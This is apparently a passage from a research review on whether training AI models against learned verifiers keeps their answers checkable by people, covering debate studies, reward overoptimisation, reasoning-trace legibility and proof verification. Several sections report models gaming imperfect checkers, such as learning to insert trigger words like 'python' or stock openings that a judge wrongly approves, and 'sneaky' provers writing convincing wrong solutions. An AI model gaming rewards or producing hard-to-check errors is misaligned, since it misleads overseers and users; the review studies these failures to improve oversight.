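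Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this prediction with language models. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write several arguments and used another model to pick the one a judge would find most convincing. This method doesn't change the model's weights. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

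The judge's two error rates, for rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones, help explain the difference. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a single adviser's right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 65%. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 55%. If the adviser always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%.

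In a debate between two copies of the same model, extra persuasiveness helps both sides, so it largely cancels out. What remains is the advantage of arguing for the truth. Khan and colleagues measure this on the Elo scale used for chess players. If d is the rating of a debater arguing for the right answer minus its rating when arguing for the wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

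If the debater arguing for the correct answer has an advantage of 100 Elo points, the judge is expected to choose that answer 64% of the time. With 200 points, the figure is 76%. In the experiments, this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive, so the judges became more accurate. The formula doesn't guarantee this growth. If added persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the false answer more, judges would become less accurate.

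Human judges in the same experiment were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

### Human studies with newer models

Two later human studies update the results from 2022 to 2024, which involve human arguments or models that are now old. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, either debated itself or acted as a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

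The average for the single adviser hides large effects in opposite directions, because people mostly followed the adviser whichever way it argued. Across the published groups combined, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% among people who heard an adviser argue for the truth. It fell from about 61% to 37% among those who heard one argue for a falsehood, so they accepted the false position roughly 63% of the time.

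Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If people responded to true and false advice at those rates, they would be more accurate with a single adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with the debate. Many deployed models are right more often than that on ordinary questions. The case for debate is stronger on questions where nobody knows how reliable the model is, or where accepting one false answer would do serious harm.

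People's confidence was also less reliable with a single adviser than with debate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser and included 507 people across five experiments. Each person judged a claim about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life, before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

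| Human study | Debaters and advisers | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The gap is close to ten points in every row, but the tasks are too different to compare accuracy levels between rows. The last row is the weakest evidence. Its percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also began ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its improvement was significant (p = 0.028), but people in the group were still wrong about more than four claims in ten.

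When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, weighting votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

These human studies used people, prompted models, or the best of several arguments. None trained the debaters' weights for a judge's approval. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters, but their judges were language models. Carro and colleagues cite two further training studies from 2026. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker model judge. This improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced exploitation of flawed rewards compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

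This kind of training usually needs a model as judge, but Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people on average and made some model judges worse. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

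## Why can verifier approval and human checking diverge?

Training for approval directly optimises the verifier's score. As that score rises, the answers' correctness and people's ability to judge it may improve or get worse. Several mechanisms could cause this divergence. Researchers have demonstrated some of them with model checkers but have tested few with people.

### Overoptimisation

Optimising answers too hard for a score can make them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human labels would have cost too much. The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised an answering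 model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters instead. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd);

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R(d) is the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting model. The distance d, the square root of KL, measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

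For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where the slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero, and falls back to 0 at d = 10. These values only illustrate the shape. KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results up to n = 1,000, so the larger run tested it on new data.

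The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score reaches about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is 7.4.

Noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then favours large positive errors as much as high gold scores, so the gold score rises, on average, by only half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

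Retraining the proxy during a run should therefore help. If a run of total distance d is divided into k rounds, with the proxy retrained for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. With the constants from the last example, a single round to d = 7.4 gains nothing, while four rounds gain about 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that each round starts where the last one ended. Kirchner and colleagues restart their prover every round, so the prediction doesn't apply directly to iterative Goodharting.

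These results are old for this field and come from GPT-3 models, but later work has mostly extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to reference answers. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

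Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The useful KL budget therefore grows only with log M, rising by about 2.3 when the number of comparisons increases tenfold. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The theory assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Iterative Goodharting breaks this assumption, because each new batch of training data comes from a prover that has beaten the previous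 verifier.

These curves track a model's judgement of quality, not how well people can check answers. People may find a good answer hard to check or a bad one easy. Suppose a prover is right 80% of the time at its peak, and people catch half of its errors. After it collapses, it is right 20% of the time, but its errors are so crude that people catch nearly all of them. The true reward has fallen, but people's accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has risen.

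Gao and colleagues acknowledge another gap, between the labels and what people actually want, which their set-up can't measure. As an example, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

### Different blind spots

Whether training against a verifier helps people depends on which errors the verifier and people each miss. If the verifier catches 70 of 100 wrong answers and people catch 60, training for approval removes those 70 and leaves the 30 that the verifier misses. The table shows three ways the errors caught by the verifier and those caught by people could overlap.

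| Blind spots | Caught by both | Only by the verifier | Only by people | By neither | People catch, before | People catch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely shared | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 60% | 33% (10 of 30) |
| Unrelated | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 60% (18 of 30) |
| Largely different | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 60% | 83% (25 of 30) |

The verifier and the people start out equally accurate in every row, yet people end up worse, unchanged or better. In general, suppose the verifier catches a share f of the errors, people catch a share h, and both catch a share b. People then catch (h − b)/(1 − f) of the errors that remain after the verifier's catches are removed. This is lower than h whenever b is greater than f × h, the overlap expected by chance, so the result depends on b as well as on the verifier's accuracy.

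Even when retraining improves the verifier, people may catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors. In the first row, people catch 10 of the 30 remaining errors. If the next verifier learns to catch those 10, people will miss all 20 that are left. If it learns to catch the other 20 instead, people will catch all 10 that are left.

The example oversimplifies training by treating it as a filter. A real prover also writes new wrong answers of the kinds its verifier misses, and its right answers may become easier or harder to accept.

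There are real cases near both extremes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including work by Zhao and colleagues on language models used as judges. Some of these judges approve a response that is only a colon, or a stock opening with no solution after it. Llama-3-70B's average false positive rate on such responses was 80.6%. Hardly anyone would accept a colon as a solution, so training against this judge would leave errors that people can catch very easily. By contrast, Wen and colleagues trained one of their rewards on people's verdicts, and people then accepted more wrong answers.

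Verifiers trained on correctness labels fall somewhere between these cases, but nobody has established where. In the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, people found it harder to judge misleading solutions from later rounds, which suggests that people and the verifier share some blind spots. But the researchers don't report how often both missed the same wrong solutions, so shared blind spots are only a possible explanation for the flat human result in iterative Goodharting. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people the errors the verifier missed, along with a random sample of the starting prover's errors, and comparing how many they catch in each group.

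Adding more model verifiers may help less than expected. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation. This is presumably because an answer that one model overrates may get a lower score from the others. But models often make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that nine leading model judges are worth only about two independent votes because their errors are so correlated.

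### Style in place of correctness

A verifier can also score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. During checkability training, the helpful prover writes mostly right solutions and the sneaky prover mostly wrong ones. Suppose 95 of 100 helpful solutions are right and 95 of 100 sneaky ones are wrong. If the two provers have recognisably different styles, a verifier that judges only by style is 95% accurate on these solutions without checking any mathematics. It will fail once a sneaky prover copies the helpful style.

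Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the styles were that different. Every 400 training steps, they trained a very small model, a discriminator, to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen helpful solution a higher "helpful" score than a randomly chosen sneaky one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

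With the SRC reward, the discriminator's AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round, so even a tiny model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly. The AUC stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the CGC reward, the roles remained easy to separate in every round.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this held back CGC training, because a verifier that can identify sneaky solutions by their style learns little from them about errors in the mathematics. They showed that the stylistic cue was available, but not that the verifiers used it. An AUC near 0.5 shows only that a very small discriminator could no longer find a useful difference in style, and a larger one might still have found one. It doesn't show that the last SRC verifier had learned to check mathematics.

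Iterative Goodharting has no helpful and sneaky roles, so this exact shortcut isn't available, but a similar one may be. Each round adds solutions from the whole course of the prover's training, and a collapsing prover writes most of its wrong solutions late in the run. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions, but they don't say whether they did so within each saved copy of the prover or only over the run as a whole. If only over the run as a whole, a verifier could learn to reject the style of a late-stage prover. The verifier would then be harder for that kind of prover to fool but no better at judging arithmetic, and the next prover would have no particular reason to write solutions that people can check.

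Another study that Gupta and Joshi review gives more direct evidence that style affects rewards. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward vanished. Rephrasing should make little difference to whether the steps are valid, so much of the gain had depended on the wording. They didn't test whether the wording also swayed people.

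### The cost of reading

A verifier processes a whole solution however long it is, but a person with 45 seconds may not finish reading it. Longer text can therefore make checking harder for people while leaving the verifier's score unchanged or even raising it. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers after optimisation, even when a short answer would have been better.

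Kirchner and colleagues list wrong solutions that scored highly with the verifier. One is for a problem in which Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, so the correct answer is that he has 48 left. The solution is about 360 words long. It discusses what "lemonade" means, where people can buy it and whether Alex's relatives pressured him, then concludes that "120 glasses of lemonade would only be 40%". At 240 words a minute, reading it takes a minute and a half, twice the time that contractors had in the main study.

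Most people would distrust that solution before finishing it. Length does more harm when the text is sensible and the error is easy to miss. The wrong solution about painting a flat is roughly 250 words long, with the faulty division near the middle. It states each room's area twice before adding them up, and later splits a bill between two people by introducing an unknown x and solving 2x = 200. It also writes each calculation twice, once inside double angle brackets. A reader has to go through all this to check four short calculations.

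A rough model illustrates how much a solution's length could affect human checking. Suppose the same mathematics is written up in 180 words and in 360 words, and a reader has 45 seconds, which is enough to read 180 words. An error is equally likely to be anywhere in the solution, and the reader recognises 80% of the errors they reach. If they run out of time before reaching the error, they guess, with a 50% chance of being right. They catch 80% of errors in the shorter solution but 65% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) in the longer one, because they reach the error only half the time.

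The human results support part of this account. Contractors were slower and less accurate when checking the long, confusing solutions from the prover trained for correctness alone. But that prover was trained without a learned verifier, so the result doesn't show that training for approval produces such solutions. Kirchner and colleagues don't report how long the solutions were in iterative Goodharting. Some training may shorten solutions, as it did in Kim and Lee's experiment, and a solution that omits a necessary step can also be hard to check. It is therefore a conjecture that the difficulty of reading long solutions contributed to the approval-only result.

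### Errors that training can exploit

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to the damage its errors will do. Gupta and Joshi argue that it matters more whether the prover can learn to trigger those errors. They call an error random if it doesn't depend on anything about the answer except whether it is right. They call an error exploitable if the verifier accepts wrong answers that have some feature, such as a particular phrase, that the prover can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

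Random errors weaken the reward without changing what it favours, as long as there aren't too many. If a verifier gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right answer earns on average 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The advantage of being right is therefore

1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers and approves 20% of wrong ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours right answers, though less strongly. If both error rates are 50%, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the prover learns nothing about correctness.

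Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept every answer containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 1% of the prover's wrong answers, the false positive rate starts at 1%. But the phrase works on every problem, while a right answer requires different reasoning each time. If the prover learns to use the phrase in every answer, the false positive rate rises to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

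Egashira and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately on arithmetic tasks. When the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which makes sense because a model that is already right more than half the time would lose reward by relying on it. The damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the extra reward it brought.

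Random errors are often much less harmful. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. The table shows this result alongside others that Gupta and Joshi collect.

| Study | Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% |
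| Zhang | Incomplete program tests that accept some wrong code | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points; accuracy on new problems barely changed |
| Egashira and colleagues | Answers containing "python" accepted | 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Judge accepts stock openings | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Li, Wu and Liu | Judge accepts some empty answers | Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs |

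The incomplete tests are an intermediate case, showing that an error can be systematic without being exploitable by a given model. They missed particular bugs, but the model didn't learn to write more programs with those bugs over 800 training steps.

Random error can do serious harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, and El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found losses ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. In one experiment, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points from entirely random rewards, but these rewards did little for other model families. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare only the direction of results, not their size.

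Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't determine how well it trains a model. They compared two kinds of judge that chose the better of two short stories, one giving only a verdict and the other writing out its reasoning first. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained story-writing models that the reference model rated higher. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501, while the one trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

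This result is less secure than the ones with planted triggers. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The reference model was itself a verdict-only judge, and it may have missed the same flaws as the smaller ones and so overrated the stories they favoured. A limited follow-up with a different model as the reference was inconclusive.

Retraining on known exploits can help. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on phrases that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse of this kind. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Verifiers in iterative Goodharting similarly became harder for the approval-only prover to beat, but not reliably harder for other attackers.

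Exploitability helps explain when a verifier approves wrong answers, but people may or may not notice the errors. They would reject an empty answer at once, even if the verifier always approved it. But they could easily miss a deep error in a program that passes the two easiest tests, because Wen and colleagues found that people's own checks also consist mostly of simple tests.

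## Is the gap visible in recent reasoning models?

The gap is partly visible in recent reasoning models, but the evidence on human checking is indirect. Existing reward models barely distinguish reasoning that a weaker model can use from reasoning that it can't, and people have given poor ratings to reasoning that is very useful for training other models. No known study has tracked how well people check a reasoning model's answers as it trains against a verifier.

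A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of words long, in which it tries approaches, backtracks and corrects itself. It then writes an answer for the user, which may come with its own explanation. Companies often hide the trace or show only a summary. The provers that Kirchner and colleagues trained wrote a single solution, which people read. A reasoning model can write a tangled trace and then a very clear answer, so a study of traces doesn't show whether people can check the answers.

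### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models working on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests. They left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because outsiders can see only summaries of those models' reasoning. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the opening part of a successful trace and had them finish the problem.

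First-order transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all the points where the researchers cut the trace. If μ(x) is their accuracy after seeing the first x% and X is the set of cut-off points, then

first-order transfer utility = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X.

The study used 50 points, from 2% to 100%. The table shows how the measure works with three points and three hypothetical strong models.

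| Strong model | Accuracy after a third | After two thirds | After the whole trace | First-order transfer utility | Second-order transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A explains each step | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| B skips steps until late on | 10% | 20% | 90% | 40% | 62% |
| C gives the answer early | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Model C shows a weakness of the first-order measure, which is highest when the trace gives the answer away. The second-order measure is meant to expose this. It uses entropy to measure the spread of the points at which the small models first get the answer right, from 0% if they always do so at the same point to 100% if every point is equally common. The figures in the table assume that a small model keeps a right answer once it has one. Roytburg and colleagues also recalculated first-order utility using only the portions of each trace before the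 correct answer appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

First-order transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39 with accuracy, so more accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions. They were the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS ones, and ranked first and third for transfer.

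The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer is only −0.17. The published figure apparently counts each model on each dataset as a separate point. Its confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from sampling only 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B is a good example of an accurate model whose traces weaker models struggle to use, but the evidence for a general trend is weak.

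Longer traces also tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.68, so the traces that are best for small models may not be best for people. Traces from OpenReasoning-32B, which came second for transfer, averaged 5,716 tokens, or roughly 4,300 words. A trace of that length takes about 18 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a person with 45 seconds would get through about 4% of it. Gemma-3-12B came seventh, with traces that averaged 686 tokens and take about two minutes to read.

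### Can a weaker model check the trace?

The correlation of up to 0.90 reported earlier suggests that a weak model that can use a mathematics trace can often check it too. That figure comes from traces in which a larger model had inserted a wrong answer midway and carried it through to the end. Roytburg and colleagues also tested natural errors. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, the correlation between transfer utility and precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) was 0.87 for natural mathematics errors. After they controlled for length, it fell to 0.48, compared with 0.84 for inserted errors.

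On the logic puzzles, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms with a high-transfer trace, but it didn't catch more of the inserted errors. A checker can therefore become more accurate without catching more errors.

GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors seem much harder to catch than errors inserted into its traces. F1, which combines precision with the share of wrong traces caught and is 1 for a perfect checker, fell from 0.83 on inserted errors to 0.47 on natural ones. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. Some of the difference may come from the problems, because a more accurate model tends to fail on harder ones. Still, studies that insert errors may underestimate how hard it is to find a strong model's own mistakes.

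### Reward models miss the difference

The same study compared transfer utility with the scores of three open reward models, two that score a whole response and one that scores each step. On 1,761 problems that all 12 strong models had solved, the correlations with first-order transfer utility were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.05. Across all the problems, the two whole-response models had correlations of −0.30 and −0.26. These correlations were weaker when every trace had a correct answer, so accuracy probably accounted for most of the association.

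Picking the trace with the highest reward would therefore do little to find one that a weaker model could use. However, the reward models scored finished traces by models that had trained mostly for correct final answers. Optimising a new model against one of these rewards could raise or lower the transfer utility of its traces, and we can't tell which from a near-zero correlation among existing traces.

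The study had no human checkers. Roytburg and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how their measures relate to people's experience.

### How readable do models and people find traces?

Ratings by a capable model are much more favourable. Emmons and colleagues had a model rate traces for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. For a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a trace that only takes the square root of 25 gets full marks for legibility but 2 out of 4 for coverage, because the reader can't see where the 25 came from.

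| Measure of the traces | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, rated by a model | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Coverage, rated by a model | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Place for first-order transfer utility, out of 12 | 3rd | 11th |

The two studies used different tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The readers also differed greatly in ability. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's capabilities determine which steps a trace has to spell out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, their main rater, may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap, while a model with a billion parameters gets stuck. People could resemble either, depending on how much they know about the subject. Emmons and colleagues also advise developers not to train on these ratings, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

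According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) also used a model judge to look for semantically meaningless text. Model judges remain common. *CLORE* (2026) uses GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, and instructs them not to judge whether the final answer is correct.

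In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning from 1 to 5. Each participant read five questions about events that overlapped in time, with the answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. One group of 25 saw raw DeepSeek-R1 traces. The others saw short summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or traces that a program had built from the relevant facts.

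| Kind of reasoning | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Traces built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four small models to imitate each kind of trace. Three of the four were most accurate after training on the raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, which people had found hardest to follow. The program's traces, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training.

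This result shows a gap between what helps a model learn and what people find readable, but it doesn't measure human checkability, because the participants didn't have to decide whether an answer was right. The small models were also imitating traces, not optimising for a verifier's score. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) appears to report the same user study, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

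The results for DeepSeek-R1 raise doubt about using weak models in place of people. Its traces helped weaker models in both studies, whether those models continued the traces or trained on them, but people found the traces tiring and hard to follow.

A reader who finds an error in a trace may still not know whether the answer is wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) uses models to label the steps of a trace and the dependencies between them, and reports that most errors play no part in deriving the final answer. Often the error is on a path that the reasoning model later abandons. Suppose a model first calculates Shawna's age as 15, then goes back to the problem, corrects her age to 9 and reaches the right answer, 45. A reader who stops at the 15 would wrongly reject that answer.

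### Do people prefer the reasoning they can check?

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) examined the reasoning that users see. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and kept 27 that it got right in all six. They then edited some of the solutions to contain a single error. Fifty people read solutions in every format and picked the step they thought was faulty, if any. The table covers four of the formats.

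| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain reasoning better. The preference is slight, at 13 of 50 people (26%) against 11 (22%). The false-alarm rates also rest on few judgements, since each person saw each format only once in this part of the study. The lowest and highest rates are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

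The gap between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is harder to explain that way. But each format had its own wording and inserted error, and some errors may have been easier to find. The format that breaks the task into smaller problems did nearly as well as plain reasoning, so structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

If the preference for plans is real, a reward model trained on it could favour plans even though people are worse at finding errors in them. Lim and colleagues didn't train a model, so this remains a prediction.

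### Proof writers trained against a learned verifier

The closest recent counterpart to iterative Goodharting is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system that writes mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained the proof writer against a learned verifier, and retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard for it to assess. The relevant text here is the finished proof.

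Mathematical experts first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained the verifier to critique each proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier could get full reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed. After they added the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores didn't change.

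The proof writer produces a proof and an assessment of it. Provided the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the written assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0 and the writer claims 1, the reward is 0. If the writer admits that the proof fails and explains why accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The reward therefore encourages the writer to point out its own mistakes, which could be a great help to a human checker.

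In the last two rounds, automatic labelling replaced the experts. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof got a label of 1. An error that every analysis missed would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure.

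Experts graded the competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that training with a learned verifier can produce correct proofs, at least after a long search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The experts saw only the proof with the highest score. The system's own verifier graded its proofs for 91 easier in-house problems.

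The experts graded the proofs for correctness. Shao and colleagues don't report how long the grading took, whether the experts missed any errors, or whether proofs from later rounds were easier to check than earlier ones. They prompt the model for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow" and penalise omitted details in the scoring, so training may well have improved readability, but nobody measured whether it did.

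### When the checker is sound but the proof is hard to read

Formal proof is the extreme case, because it replaces the fallible verifier with one that is practically impossible to fool. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks proofs written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person may still be unable to follow the argument.

Lean can confirm that 5 × (3 × 3) = 45 from a one-word instruction to do the calculation, and it can confirm that 5 × (5 × 3) = 75 just as easily, since both are true. The wrong solution about Shawna's father makes its mistake earlier, when it translates the story into arithmetic, and a person still has to catch that. But with Lean, the person needs to read only the statement of the theorem, not the proof. Formal checking can therefore make it much easier for people to decide whether to accept a result,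 even if the proof is unreadable.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026 shows how important human checkability could become. An unnamed internal model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had formalised about 300 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and acknowledged that proofs it had not formally checked might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch.

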